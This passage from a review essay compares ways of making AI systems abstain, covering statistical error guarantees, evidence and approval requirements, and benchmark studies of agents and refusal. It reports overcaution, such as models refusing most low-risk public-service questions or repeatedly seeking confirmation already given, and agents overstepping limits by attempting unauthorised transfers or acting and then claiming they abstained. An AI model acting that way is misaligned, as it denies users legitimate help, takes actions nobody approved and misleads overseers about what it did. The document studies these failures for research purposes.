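Conformal methods also set a rule from labelled cases. They assume only that the next case is exchangeable with those cases, meaning that it could equally well have been any one of them. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used such a method to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". They limited wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, which Traub and colleagues call generalized risk. Raising the threshold can never increase that share, so the method needs no correction for testing several thresholds. With $E$ errors on $N$ calibration questions and a limit $\alpha$, the system uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

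$$\frac{E+1}{N+1}\le\alpha.$$

This amounts to adding one imaginary question that the system gets wrong. In the example, 36 errors in 1,000 questions become 37 in 1,001, or 3.7%. That is below the 5% limit, so the system may answer 90% of cases.

The higher coverage comes partly from a weaker guarantee. The conformal limit holds on average over all possible calibration sets. If 500 hospitals each calibrated their own copy of a system, the expected error rate across them would be at most 5%, but some hospitals could be well above it. A high-probability bound applies to the threshold that a particular hospital ends up with, and it fails in at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibrations. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a formula for converting the average limit into a high-probability bound. With 1,000 calibration questions, a threshold set to keep the average error rate at or below 5% also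 keeps the error rate below about 8.8% with 95% probability. An insurer covering hundreds of separately calibrated systems could use the average limit, but a regulator licensing a single system needs the high-probability bound.

Counting errors per question asked also permits systems that few people would call reliable. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong makes errors on 5% of all questions, so it meets a 5% limit.

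In experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, the confidence score was the expected number of ten further answers that would agree with the first. After calibration on 3,200 puzzles about people's schedules, with a 10% limit on the error rate, the model answered 8.2% of new puzzles wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. When the score was the probability the model assigned to the exact wording of its answer, the model abstained on 21.9%. The average and high-probability methods gave nearly the same results once the calibration set was large, except for one bound that suits this kind of data poorly.

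### The confidence-interval rule

Dong and Shinnou (2026) returned to selective risk and high-probability bounds in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They tested seven open models on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. Their confidence score measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. They split each data set in half at random 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. If no threshold passed, they recorded a failed calibration. The table gives their TriviaQA results with the exact binomial bound. Coverage is averaged over the successful calibrations.

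| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage at a 5% limit | Failed calibrations at 5% | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 of 100 | 93.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 0 | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 0 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% |
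| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |

Average test error stayed below the limit in almost every setting. Qwen2.5 14B was the most accurate model but answered less often than Llama at the 5% limit, probably because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

However, the experiments do not quite follow the theorem. The theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides $\delta$ by their number. The experiments treated every observed score as a candidate threshold and used the full $\delta$ for each test. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order from strictest to loosest and needs no correction because it stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm goes through the whole list, even after a failure, and keeps the last threshold that passes.

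A system can pass calibration and still exceed its error limit. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna 13B met the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 calibrations, and its test error in those 14 averaged 5.5%. Even a correct procedure can produce this pattern, because it limits how often an unsafe threshold passes across all calibrations but does not ensure that most passes are sound. If a system almost never deserves to pass, most of its passes will be due to chance. A deployer could exploit this by testing an inadequate system repeatedly. With a 5% chance of passing each time, 14 attempts on fresh samples give a better than even chance of at least one pass. A regulator therefore needs to know how many times the deployer tried.

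Raising the threshold can also increase selective risk. If a system makes one error in 50 answers and a stricter threshold removes ten correct ones, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues pointed out that the 2017 binary search may therefore miss its target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a newer method that picks the loosest threshold whose calibration errors look acceptable. With 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, that method's true error rate is 20.8%.

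The excess is small, but the method was supposed to guarantee none. The corrected method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it by a limited number of cases. For Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA, again with a 20% limit, the corrected method answered 39.0% of questions with 10.4% errors, whereas the flawed method answered 63.8% with 20.2% errors. The corrected method's guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, and the 95% confidence applies only to the starting threshold. Certificates should make clear whether "95%" refers to an average over calibration sets or to confidence in a particular threshold.

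### How many cases a proof takes

The smallest useful sample is one without errors. With $k=0$, the equation for the bound reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$, so the number of answers needed to show an error rate below $b$ is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

At 95% confidence, proving that the error rate is below 1% requires 299 answered cases, and proving that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. The calibration set must be larger because the system abstains on part of it. If the system answers 60% of cases, the deployer needs about 499 labelled cases for the 1% limit and 4,992 for the 0.1% limit. These figures assume a single threshold fixed in advance. With 20 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, the 1% limit requires 597 answered cases instead of 299.

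For a 1% limit, one error raises the number of answers required to 473, and two raise it to 628. The choice of bound affects this number even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou also tried, needs 14,979 error-free answers to show a rate below 1%. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, it failed in all 100 calibrations for six of the seven models.

A system whose true error rate is exactly 1% will almost always fail a test for a 1% limit. It has only a 5% chance of answering 299 cases without an error, and a larger sample does not help, because the test is designed to reject such a system 95% of the time. To pass reliably, a system must be clearly better than the limit. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% passes the 299-case test only 22% of the time, but it passes 79% of the time when the test uses 2,000 cases and allows up to 12 errors.

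If the Utah renewal system's true error rate were 0.8%, the rate of disagreement with clinicians that Fortune reported, Doctronic would need roughly 14,000 clinician-checked renewals for a four-in-five chance of proving that the rate is below 1%. A system can therefore fail the test because the sample was too small, even when its error rate is under the limit.

The proof also depends on accurate labels. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model judge whether long answers were correct, and it made four mistakes in 100 hand-checked cases. They concluded that the measured error rate could be up to five percentage points below the true one, a gap as large as the stricter of their two limits. Marking correct answers as wrong reduces coverage. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) flipped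 a tenth of the calibration labels at random, and one model's coverage under a 10% limit fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. If graders wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, even a perfect system will fail a 1% test, so the kind of limit a hospital would want requires very careful graders.

### Errors hidden by the average

A limit on the average error rate permits much higher error rates in some subgroups. In the example, suppose that 60 of the 600 patients in the most reliable group have kidney disease and that all six errors occur in these 60. The rule still passes, with an upper bound of 2.3% on the average error rate, but one in ten of the patients with kidney disease gets a wrong answer.

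The same thing happens among the least certain answers. When Wang and colleagues, who found the counterexample, loosened a certified threshold for Qwen2.5 32B on CommonsenseQA, the model answered about ten more questions in every hundred. It got 23% of those extra answers wrong, above the 20% limit, but its overall error rate was only 7.8% because it made few mistakes on the easier questions. This is acceptable under the guarantee view, whereas Chow's rule is applied to each answer's own chance of being wrong.

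Salem and colleagues try to guarantee the limit for every group at once. They arrange the calibration cases in a tree, from all cases at the top to more specific groups below, and look for a separate threshold at each point. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of groups makes all the guarantees hold together. The system first compares a new case with the threshold for its most specific group. If that threshold rejects the case, the system tries the next broader group, and it abstains if every threshold rejects the case. Cases that reach a broader group are harder than average because the more specific thresholds have already accepted the easy ones, so the method calibrates each broader threshold only on the calibration cases that remain.

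The test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions grouped as easy, medium or hard. The error rate limit was 10% at 95% confidence, and the calibration was repeated on 500 random splits.

| Model | Coverage: one threshold → group thresholds | Error rate | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
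| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

The single-threshold method exceeded the limit about twice as often as the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the method also chose among 100 candidates without correcting for their number. The group method never exceeded the limit for two of the models, but it withheld many correct answers. For Qwen, it withheld about 320 per 1,000 questions while avoiding roughly 50 errors, or more than six correct answers for each error avoided. The resulting error rate of 1.8% was far below the 10% allowed, so much of the lost coverage was not needed to meet the limit. Dropping the correction for the number of groups would have restored about 11 percentage points of coverage with no violations in these tests, but there would have been no proof covering all groups.

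Separate guarantees for each group also require more data. With a 10% limit, a group needs 29 error-free answers at 95% confidence. With a 1% limit and five groups, each group needs 459, or 2,295 in all. Salem and colleagues apply the broader threshold to any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases. Patients with a rare condition would then have no guarantee of their own, although they may need it most. The groups in this experiment were levels of difficulty, mostly defined by the model's confidence. A hospital would have to group patients by age, language or diagnosis, and the resulting differences in who gets an answer raise questions of fairness.

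### When the cases or the model change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Salem and colleagues broke that assumption mildly by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and testing on a mix in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%. Most of the breaches were probably small, since Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level eliminated the breaches for both models. A hospital that knows which groups it serves can therefore use separate thresholds to protect itself against a change in their proportions, but not against kinds of cases it has never seen.

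*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined those harder changes in language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a program that routes customer messages might. The researchers certified thresholds on familiar tasks to keep the error rate within 10%, with 90% confidence. They then tested the thresholds in nine changed settings, with three training runs each. The changes included new subjects, different proportions of correct labels and requests that fitted none of the options. For the smaller model, thresholds on its highest option probability broke the limit in 15 of 27 tests, and the average error rate was 16.0%. Thresholds on a score trained to predict errors broke it in 5 tests, and the average error rate was 6.4%. For the larger model, the two kinds of threshold broke the limit in 5 and 3 tests respectively. A better score thus makes the limit more likely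 to hold after a change, but Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for a change that the calibration data do not represent.

An operator can watch for such changes and switch to a stricter threshold when an alarm goes off. In these experiments, alarms based on how unfamiliar the inputs looked detected new subjects within about a dozen cases but missed nearly all changes in the proportions of the correct labels. A separate test on the model's predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 cases. Switching thresholds helped only partly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that the models often got wrong with high confidence, it reduced the share of simulated streams over the limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

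Changing the system itself can also void the certificate. Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's certified threshold and changed only the prompt, to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating brought it down to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new tasks and certified new thresholds on 160 cases per task. The smaller model then exceeded the 10% limit on its original tasks, with an error rate of 11.6%. On financial news, it answered only about five of 400 test cases and got two of them wrong.

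A guarantee therefore expires whenever the model, the prompt or the population changes, and renewing it requires new labelled cases. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions, 25 labelled cases were too few to certify any threshold under a 10% limit. With 50 cases, the model could answer 27.7% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70.4%. A vendor that updates its model every month would need about 6,000 labelled cases a year to certify a 1% limit at 60% coverage, even if no test found an error.

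### Meeting the limit by answering almost nothing

A system can meet any error limit by abstaining, which is the most serious objection to the guarantee view. When Saeed and colleagues tightened their limit to 5%, their full method had no violations in 54 tests across the two models. But they call the result vacuous, because the method answered none of the shifted cases with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one. Wang and colleagues' repaired method kept Qwen2.5 7B within a 20% limit on TriviaQA, but answered only 0.4% of the questions.

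A deployer can also deliberately restrict a system to easy cases. A renewal system could approve only one harmless drug for young patients with complete records, collect 299 correct approvals and advertise an error rate proven to be below 1%. The claim would be true and every abstention would follow a published threshold, but nearly every patient would still have to wait for a physician. The certificate would meet the first two conditions of the working definition without showing that anyone was available to take the remaining cases.

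Even an honest deployer can have a system that answers nothing if the limit is too strict for the data. With a 1% limit, none of the three rules in the example passes, because the bound for the most reliable group is 2.3%. The system must then abstain on all 1,000 cases, which can do more harm than answering them all. An error limit therefore needs to be paired with a minimum coverage, and if no threshold satisfies both, the system is not ready for that use.

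## Abstaining when the required evidence or authority is missing

The cost and guarantee views both let a system answer once it is likely enough to be right. The evidence view adds that, in high-stakes uses, even a confident system must abstain unless it can show the support that the task demands, such as a document, a test result or a person's approval. Similarly, a pharmacist who is 99% sure that a physician would renew a prescription generally still needs the physician's authorisation before dispensing the drug.

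The case for abstaining is clearest when permission is missing. Predicting that a patient would consent does not replace their consent, and a bank cannot defend an unauthorised transfer by showing that most customers would have agreed to it. Evidence matters for a similar reason, because someone who receives an adverse decision can dispute a payslip or a scan but can do little to challenge a system's 99% confidence. Missing documents are also easier to detect than misplaced confidence, since an auditor only has to check the file.

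### Asserted, denied or undetermined

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) develops this view for claims, borrowing from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone proves or refutes it. On Brouwer's account, the statement that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π is not yet true or false. Jülich takes from this a rule about speech, that nobody should assert a claim without being able to produce the basis for it. He does not apply Brouwer's theory of truth to the world at large.

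A system under this rule labels each claim Asserted, Denied or Undetermined. It may assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that outsiders can inspect and challenge. The labels describe what the system is entitled to state, so a true claim can still be Undetermined.

The certificate lists the claim, the support for it, the assumptions behind that support, the cases it covers, its date and the origin of each item. One part concerns the system's own calculation, such as a proven range for its score. The other part consists of public records that meet a declared standard. An auditor must be able to check both without taking the vendor's word. If the operator withholds a required item, the system must return Undetermined.

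For a claim that depends on a score, suppose the system can prove that the score lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and the declared threshold is $\tau$. The output is then

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{Asserted} & \text{if } \ell \ge \tau,\\
\text{Denied} & \text{if } u < \tau,\\
\text{Undetermined} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Jülich illustrates the rule with a fictional chatbot. Citizens ask it whether a minister took bribes for oil leases, and the threshold is 0.7. At first the only evidence is press reports and anonymous allegations, and the provable range runs from 0.42 to 0.81, depending on how much weight the reports deserve. The range includes the threshold, so the answer is Undetermined, whereas an ordinary chatbot with a score of 0.73 might reply that the minister is probably corrupt. When a congressional committee then publishes contracts and sworn testimony, the range moves to 0.76–0.84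 and the chatbot may assert the claim. If the inquiry had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12–0.29 and the chatbot could have denied it.

Every Undetermined output carries one of four reason codes.

| Code | Why the system abstains | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| U-EVIDENCE | The available sources do not yet justify asserting or denying the claim | New records |
| U-SCOPE | The case is outside the declared scope, or nobody can verify an identity or a source | Verification, or a system meant for such cases |
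| U-MODEL | The provable range includes the threshold | A more precise calculation |
| U-COMPUTE | The system found no certificate within its time and computing limits | A larger budget |

These codes are more useful to a physician or caseworker than "certainty below threshold", because they show whether to look for a document, rerun the calculation or send the case elsewhere.

### Why Undetermined is not a setting

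Jülich proves a short lemma about systems with only two outputs, Asserted and Denied. If such a system answers every case within its scope, and every answer comes with a certificate that passes the check and settles the question, then running the system and checking the certificate is a proven method for deciding any case in that scope. Few realistic tasks have such a method, so an operator who insists on an answer every time must give some answers without a certificate.

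Jülich himself calls the lemma elementary. It shows that a system that requires certificates will need a third output unless its task is fully decidable, but not that certificates are worth requiring.

He therefore rejects the usual treatment of abstention as a setting that trades coverage against errors. In his scheme, a contract fixes the scope, the checking method, the computing budget, the standard of evidence, the threshold and the date of the record. The operator can't adjust anything after that, and the system either finds a certificate for a case or does not.

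The operator can still adjust the contract. A smaller computing budget produces more abstentions, and a narrower scope removes hard cases from the statistics. Jülich also allows the range to come from a conformal method. Someone must then choose its confidence level, and a 90% range is usually narrower than a 99% range. He acknowledges that vendors could exploit such choices and wants outside auditors to be able to see them and any changes. His scheme is an improvement because it moves the tuning into a document that others can read, but someone still indirectly chooses how often the system abstains.

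### A claim that is 99% likely

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to find people who were overpaid. The model gives each of 1,000 recipients with a certain pattern of bank deposits a 99% chance of having been overpaid, and past cases show that this figure is accurate. The agency's rules require payslips for the period in question, and none of these recipients has payslips on file.

Under the cost view, the agency could probably send the debt notices. If a wrong notice is 50 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for sending one is a 0.98 probability that it is correct. The guarantee view could also allow the notices, because six errors in 600 test cases gave an upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate in the earlier example, which is within a 5% limit. Under the evidence view, all 1,000 cases are Undetermined with the code U-EVIDENCE, and the next step is to request the payslips.

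Sending the notices would wrong about ten people, which counts as much as 500 delays, while abstaining would delay all 1,000 cases. Defenders of the evidence view accept the greater total harm because the evidence in a notice affects whether its recipient can contest it. Recipients who see the payslips can check the calculation and point out a mistake, but those who learn only that 99% of similar people were overpaid cannot tell whether they are among the ten exceptions. They would have to prove that they were not overpaid, without being shown any evidence about their own case that they could dispute.

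*The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on indirect evidence, averaged income, to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission found the method unlawful in 2023. The paper attributes the failure to a missing layer of governance, with no register of sources, no published criteria for review and no route to a human caseworker.

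### Stopping before an unauthorised action

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, apply the evidence view to AI agents that edit records, make payments or manage servers. They argue that current tests reward what they call compliance bias, an agent's tendency to go ahead without the information or permission it needs. Some tests of web agents, for example, give zero points both for abstaining and for leaking a user's credit card details.

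Their alternative, informed abstention, is to pause before a specific action. Three kinds of gap trigger the pause, and each leads to its own recovery step.

| Gap | Trigger | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A required detail is missing or ambiguous | Ask for that detail | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when two employees are called Sarah |
| Verification | The agent cannot confirm the current state or the result of its last action | Make one limited check, then hand off if it fails | After a restart, the server does not report that it is running |
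| Authority | The action creates a commitment that nobody has explicitly approved | State the exact action and ask for approval | A $5,000 bonus with no authorisation |

The designers define these gaps for each software tool in advance, so the trigger does not depend on the agent's general confidence. The bonus tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason. If the agent calls it without a reason, a separate program blocks the call and names the missing field. It then records the time, the tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and the outcome. This closely fits the working definition of admissible abstention because it has a declared rule, a trigger that others can check and a defined next step.

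Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put the check outside the model because instructions in a prompt are easy to override. A malicious web page can lead an agent to ignore the usual rules, but it cannot stop an external program from checking for an empty field. Approval is harder to check because people express it in many ways, so a second language model judges whether the user has approved the action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend showing this second model only the user's latest message, which gives an attacker little opportunity to mislead it, but in their experiment it received the whole conversation.

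The design was tested on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 hazardous tasks, the agent should pause because required evidence or authority is missing. In the other 24, which were safe, the user had explicitly authorised the action. Seven models attempted the tasks with no abstention policy, with a policy in the prompt only, and with the external check. Each table cell gives the percentage of hazardous tasks blocked, then the percentage of authorised tasks completed.

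| Model | No policy | Prompt only | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 25.0 | 75.8 / 4.2 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |
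| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 54.2 | 77.5 / 66.7 | 88.3 / 83.3 |

With the external check, every model blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous tasks and completed between 75% and 92% of the authorised ones. Putting the policy in the prompt had erratic effects. GPT-4o became safer but completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation it had already been given.

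The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the external check. The prompt for the condition without a policy told agents to work efficiently and not delay, which encouraged them to act. The prompt used with the external check told the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed, but the prompt-only condition lacked this instruction. Some of the improvement on authorised tasks may come from that difference. There were also only 24 authorised tasks, and 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 90%. Each original scenario had five paraphrases, so the 24 tasks probably represent only four distinct situations.

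Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that in the hazardous tasks the check did not block, the agent declined before calling any tool. If so, these cases may not have caused harm, but the external check left no record of them, so an auditor could not tell a sensible pause from a crash. They also caution that two domains are too few to generalise from, and that an organisation with hundreds of tools would need experts to write the conditions for each one.

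### Whether agents stop without an external check

Agents would have less need of an external check if they reliably stopped on their own. *AgentAbstain* tests whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes the action wrong or unjustified. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should abstain, the file is still marked 2024, but the official registry lists 2025 as the approved version.

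An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one version and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task can expect at most 25%. The benchmark checks the log of actions as well as the agent's final message, so an agent cannot pass by making a payment and then claiming it declined.

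The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that required action and 59.1% of those that required abstention. They did best when a necessary tool was unavailable, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when sources contradicted each other, passing 28%. Agents were no better at abstaining when the task would change records than when it only involved writing a report. The comparison covered models available by May 2026, and each model ran each task once.

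When abstention was the right response, the models failed in three ways. In 19.7% of runs they went ahead without objection. In 17.8% they did not act but also did not say that they were declining, which leaves the user unsure what happened. In 2.6% they acted and then told the user that they had abstained. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not contain enough money.

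When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information to the agent. Two models noted that a required verification tool was missing and then transferred $500 anyway. This supports putting the check outside the agent, since an external program can block a payment even when the agent doesn't act on what it has read.

Robots show a similar tendency. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave robot-planning models 6,069 instructions that called for abstention, along with photographs of the scene. Some instructions, for instance, mentioned absent objects, and others required a sense of smell that the robot did not have. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robotics, abstained on 16.5%. Across the models, abstention was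 most common when an object was missing (41.3%) and least common when the instruction fitted several objects (2.6%), in which case the models usually picked one without asking.

Adding an abstention policy and examples to the prompt raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. This doesn't establish that the prompt solved the problem, because the test contained no instructions that the robot should carry out, and a robot that never moved would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's failure on the authorised office tasks shows why tests should also include such instructions.

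### One policy layer around ten models

The Flinders University study by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tests whether a shared policy layer can make different models behave alike. They put 146 questions about South Australian public services to ten models from five vendors. The questions covered 22 areas, including court procedure, mental health crises and bushfire preparation. The correct response to 16 of the questions was to refuse.

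Each model answered under four conditions. In the first, it received only the question. Two others added retrieval, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model. The fourth added a policy layer with three parts: rules that vary with the type of question, a register of 951 government sources, and a required response format. In this format, the model must state whether the sources are sufficient, whether it is refusing or escalating the question, and whether a person should review the answer. A program flags incomplete responses but does not block them.

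| Condition | Refusal rates across models | Spread in percentage points | Average overlap of refused questions | Responses with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 1.4% to 97.3% | 95.9 | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| Basic retrieval | 2.1% to 39.7% | 37.7 | 0.13 | 60.5% |
| Stronger retrieval | 2.1% to 37.0% | 34.9 | 0.14 | 60.4% |
| Policy layer | 6.8% to 28.8% | 21.9 | 0.33 | 76.8% |

Without retrieval or a policy layer, GPT-5.4-mini refused two questions and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 142. The spread in refusal rates fell from 95.9 percentage points to 34.9 with retrieval alone and to 21.9 with the policy layer. But retrieval alone did not make the models refuse the same questions. Overlap, measured as the number of questions both models in a pair refused divided by the number either refused, rose only with the policy layer.

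The refusals also became more accurate. With the policy layer, Opus refused 24 questions, including all 16 that it should have refused. GPT-4.1-mini refused 14, 13 of them correctly, and scored slightly better on a measure that counts both missed and needless refusals. Opus's refusals of the 56 low-risk questions fell from 52 to none with the policy layer. On a separate test designed to elicit invented regulatory material, the share of responses containing such material fell from 23.3% to 3.3%, or to 6.7% under stricter marking.

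Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose that the policy layer used some of the answer key, which is a serious limitation. For 43 questions, the benchmark's labels triggered extra instructions about refusing, escalating or taking care. A deployed system would need a classifier to identify such questions, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong. On the other 103 questions, the policy layer still narrowed the spread, by a factor of 5.2 compared with 4.4 overall. But the average overlap was 0.105, below the 0.127 for the models alone, so much of the apparent agreement about what to refuse came from the labels. The study cannot measure correct refusals on these 103 questions, because the models should have refused none of them. The retrieval system also used the benchmark's list of correct sources to rank those documents first, which probably helped with citations.

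The study has other limits. Opus accounts for much of the initial spread, and without it the policy layer narrows the spread by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4.4. With only 16 expected refusals, one or two questions can noticeably change a model's score. The researchers used a single prompt and a local set of sources, and language models drafted and vetted 64 of the 146 questions.

Most of the refusals in the study were safety refusals, since the label marks questions that are unsafe to answer. The results therefore show more about applying a policy consistently than about abstaining for lack of evidence. The escalation results are less encouraging. Even with hints from the labels, GPT-4.1-mini escalated only four of the 14 questions that needed it. GPT-5.5 escalated 13, but fewer than a third of all its escalations were correct.

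### Certificates that do not support the answer

An answer can come with a certificate that doesn't support its claim. The policy layer in the Flinders study includes a program that checks each citation against the retrieved evidence. On average, about 27% of the citations in a response passed. Llama 3.1 8B cited a source in 87.0% of its responses, more than any other model, but 6.7% of its citations passed. Opus cited a source less often, in 78.1% of its responses, and 58.5% of its citations passed. A rule that requires only a citation would therefore favour Llama, even though its citations were among the least reliable.

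A model may cite a relevant source that it did not use to produce its answer. For example, when asked who runs a company, it may give a name it learned in training and cite whichever document it was given. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the names in the question and documents with invented ones while keeping the relationships between them. If the documents say that Person B is chief executive of Company A, and the new version renames them Elian Voss and Nova, a model that relies on the documents should now answer "Elian Voss". The method makes three such versions and translates the answers back to the original names. With exact matching, the system answers only if at least two of the three agree with its original answer.

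On a test where the documents did not justify an answer, this method raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate from 5.1% to 70.1%. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several passages, the model abstained on only 0.3% of questions. A competing method that judged whether the documents were sufficient reached 70.7% on the first test, but abstained on almost half the questions in a third test, where GPT-5.1 alone had answered 91% correctly. It is therefore possible to detect unsupported answers without giving up most of the supported ones, though this method missed nearly a third of the unsupported answers. The method works best for questions about named people, places and organisations. Nguyen and colleagues chose the required level of agreement on 500 trial cases, so checking whether evidence supports an answer reintroduces the statistical thresholds that the evidence view was meant to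 avoid.

### Sound judgments without documents

Many good professional judgments lack documented evidence. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is deteriorating before any measurement shows it, and a model trained on thousands of patients may detect a pattern that nobody can document. A strict evidence rule would exclude both judgments. Approval can also be informal. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that their approach favours explicit approval, although some organisations give approval verbally, negotiate it among several people or grant it afterwards. In such an organisation, an agent would keep stopping before actions that everyone involved considers authorised.

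Jülich partly avoids the problem by limiting his rule to high-stakes uses with time for checking, and he accepts that tasks such as emergency braking don't leave enough time. He also allows statistical results to form part of a certificate if they specify the group they apply to. For example, a hospital could declare that a proven error rate among similar patients is enough to support an alert that calls a nurse, but not a decision to operate.

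That concession brings the evidence view close to the guarantee view. The remaining disagreement is about whether facts about a group can justify a decision about one person, which plausibly depends on what the decision does. A debt notice accuses someone of owing money, so there is a strong case for requiring evidence about that person. An unnecessary alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but waiting for individual proof could do the patient much greater harm.

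### Who decides what is enough

Jülich leaves it to legislatures, professional bodies and other accountable institutions to decide which evidence counts and how much is needed, and concedes that agreement may be very hard to reach on politically divisive questions. Even a list of official sources involves many such decisions. When three language models reviewed the 951 entries in the Flinders register for errors in their titles, owners and addresses, only 741 passed. With the policy layer, 85.2% of answers about public services met the marking criteria, but only 35.0% of those about housing did, which the researchers attribute to a lack of relevant sources in the register. People with housing problems would get less help because of choices made by whoever compiled the register.

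Defenders of the evidence view reply that outsiders can inspect and contest these faults. A recipient of a debt notice can show that a payslip belongs to someone else, a tenants' group can ask for more housing sources, and a court can rule that the standard of evidence is too low. In Jülich's scheme, a successful challenge must change the claim's status and leave a record. The Flinders study supports this reply, because its researchers found that most citations failed and could do so only because the answers named their sources. They would have had nothing to check if they had received an unexplained answer with a score of 0.99.

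The reply is weaker when nobody is able to challenge a certificate. A challenge takes time and expertise, and Jülich acknowledges that many institutions lack the resources even to audit such a system. A successful challenge also comes too late for a patient who has taken the wrong drug or a company that has lost its database. Someone therefore needs to check the evidence and authority before an irreversible action, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose.

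Contestability also does not limit how often the system is wrong. Jülich states that a certificate shows only that the output follows from the declared calculation and the public record. If 5% of the payslips in the agency's files belong to the wrong person, up to 5% of its debt notices could be wrong even if all of them have certificates. The agency would discover this only by testing a sample of decided cases against independent records, as the guarantee view requires.

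## The case against making abstention a requirement

Opponents of a requirement can accept that AI systems make harmful errors, but object that a duty to abstain addresses only those errors and not the harm to people who needed an answer and did not get one. They also argue that some groups would go without answers more often than others, and that a deployer could pass off a refusal to serve someone as technical caution. Some would prefer that the system answer and state its confidence. Most of these objections are reasons to revise a requirement, but a few are reasons to reject it for particular uses.

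### Harm from silence

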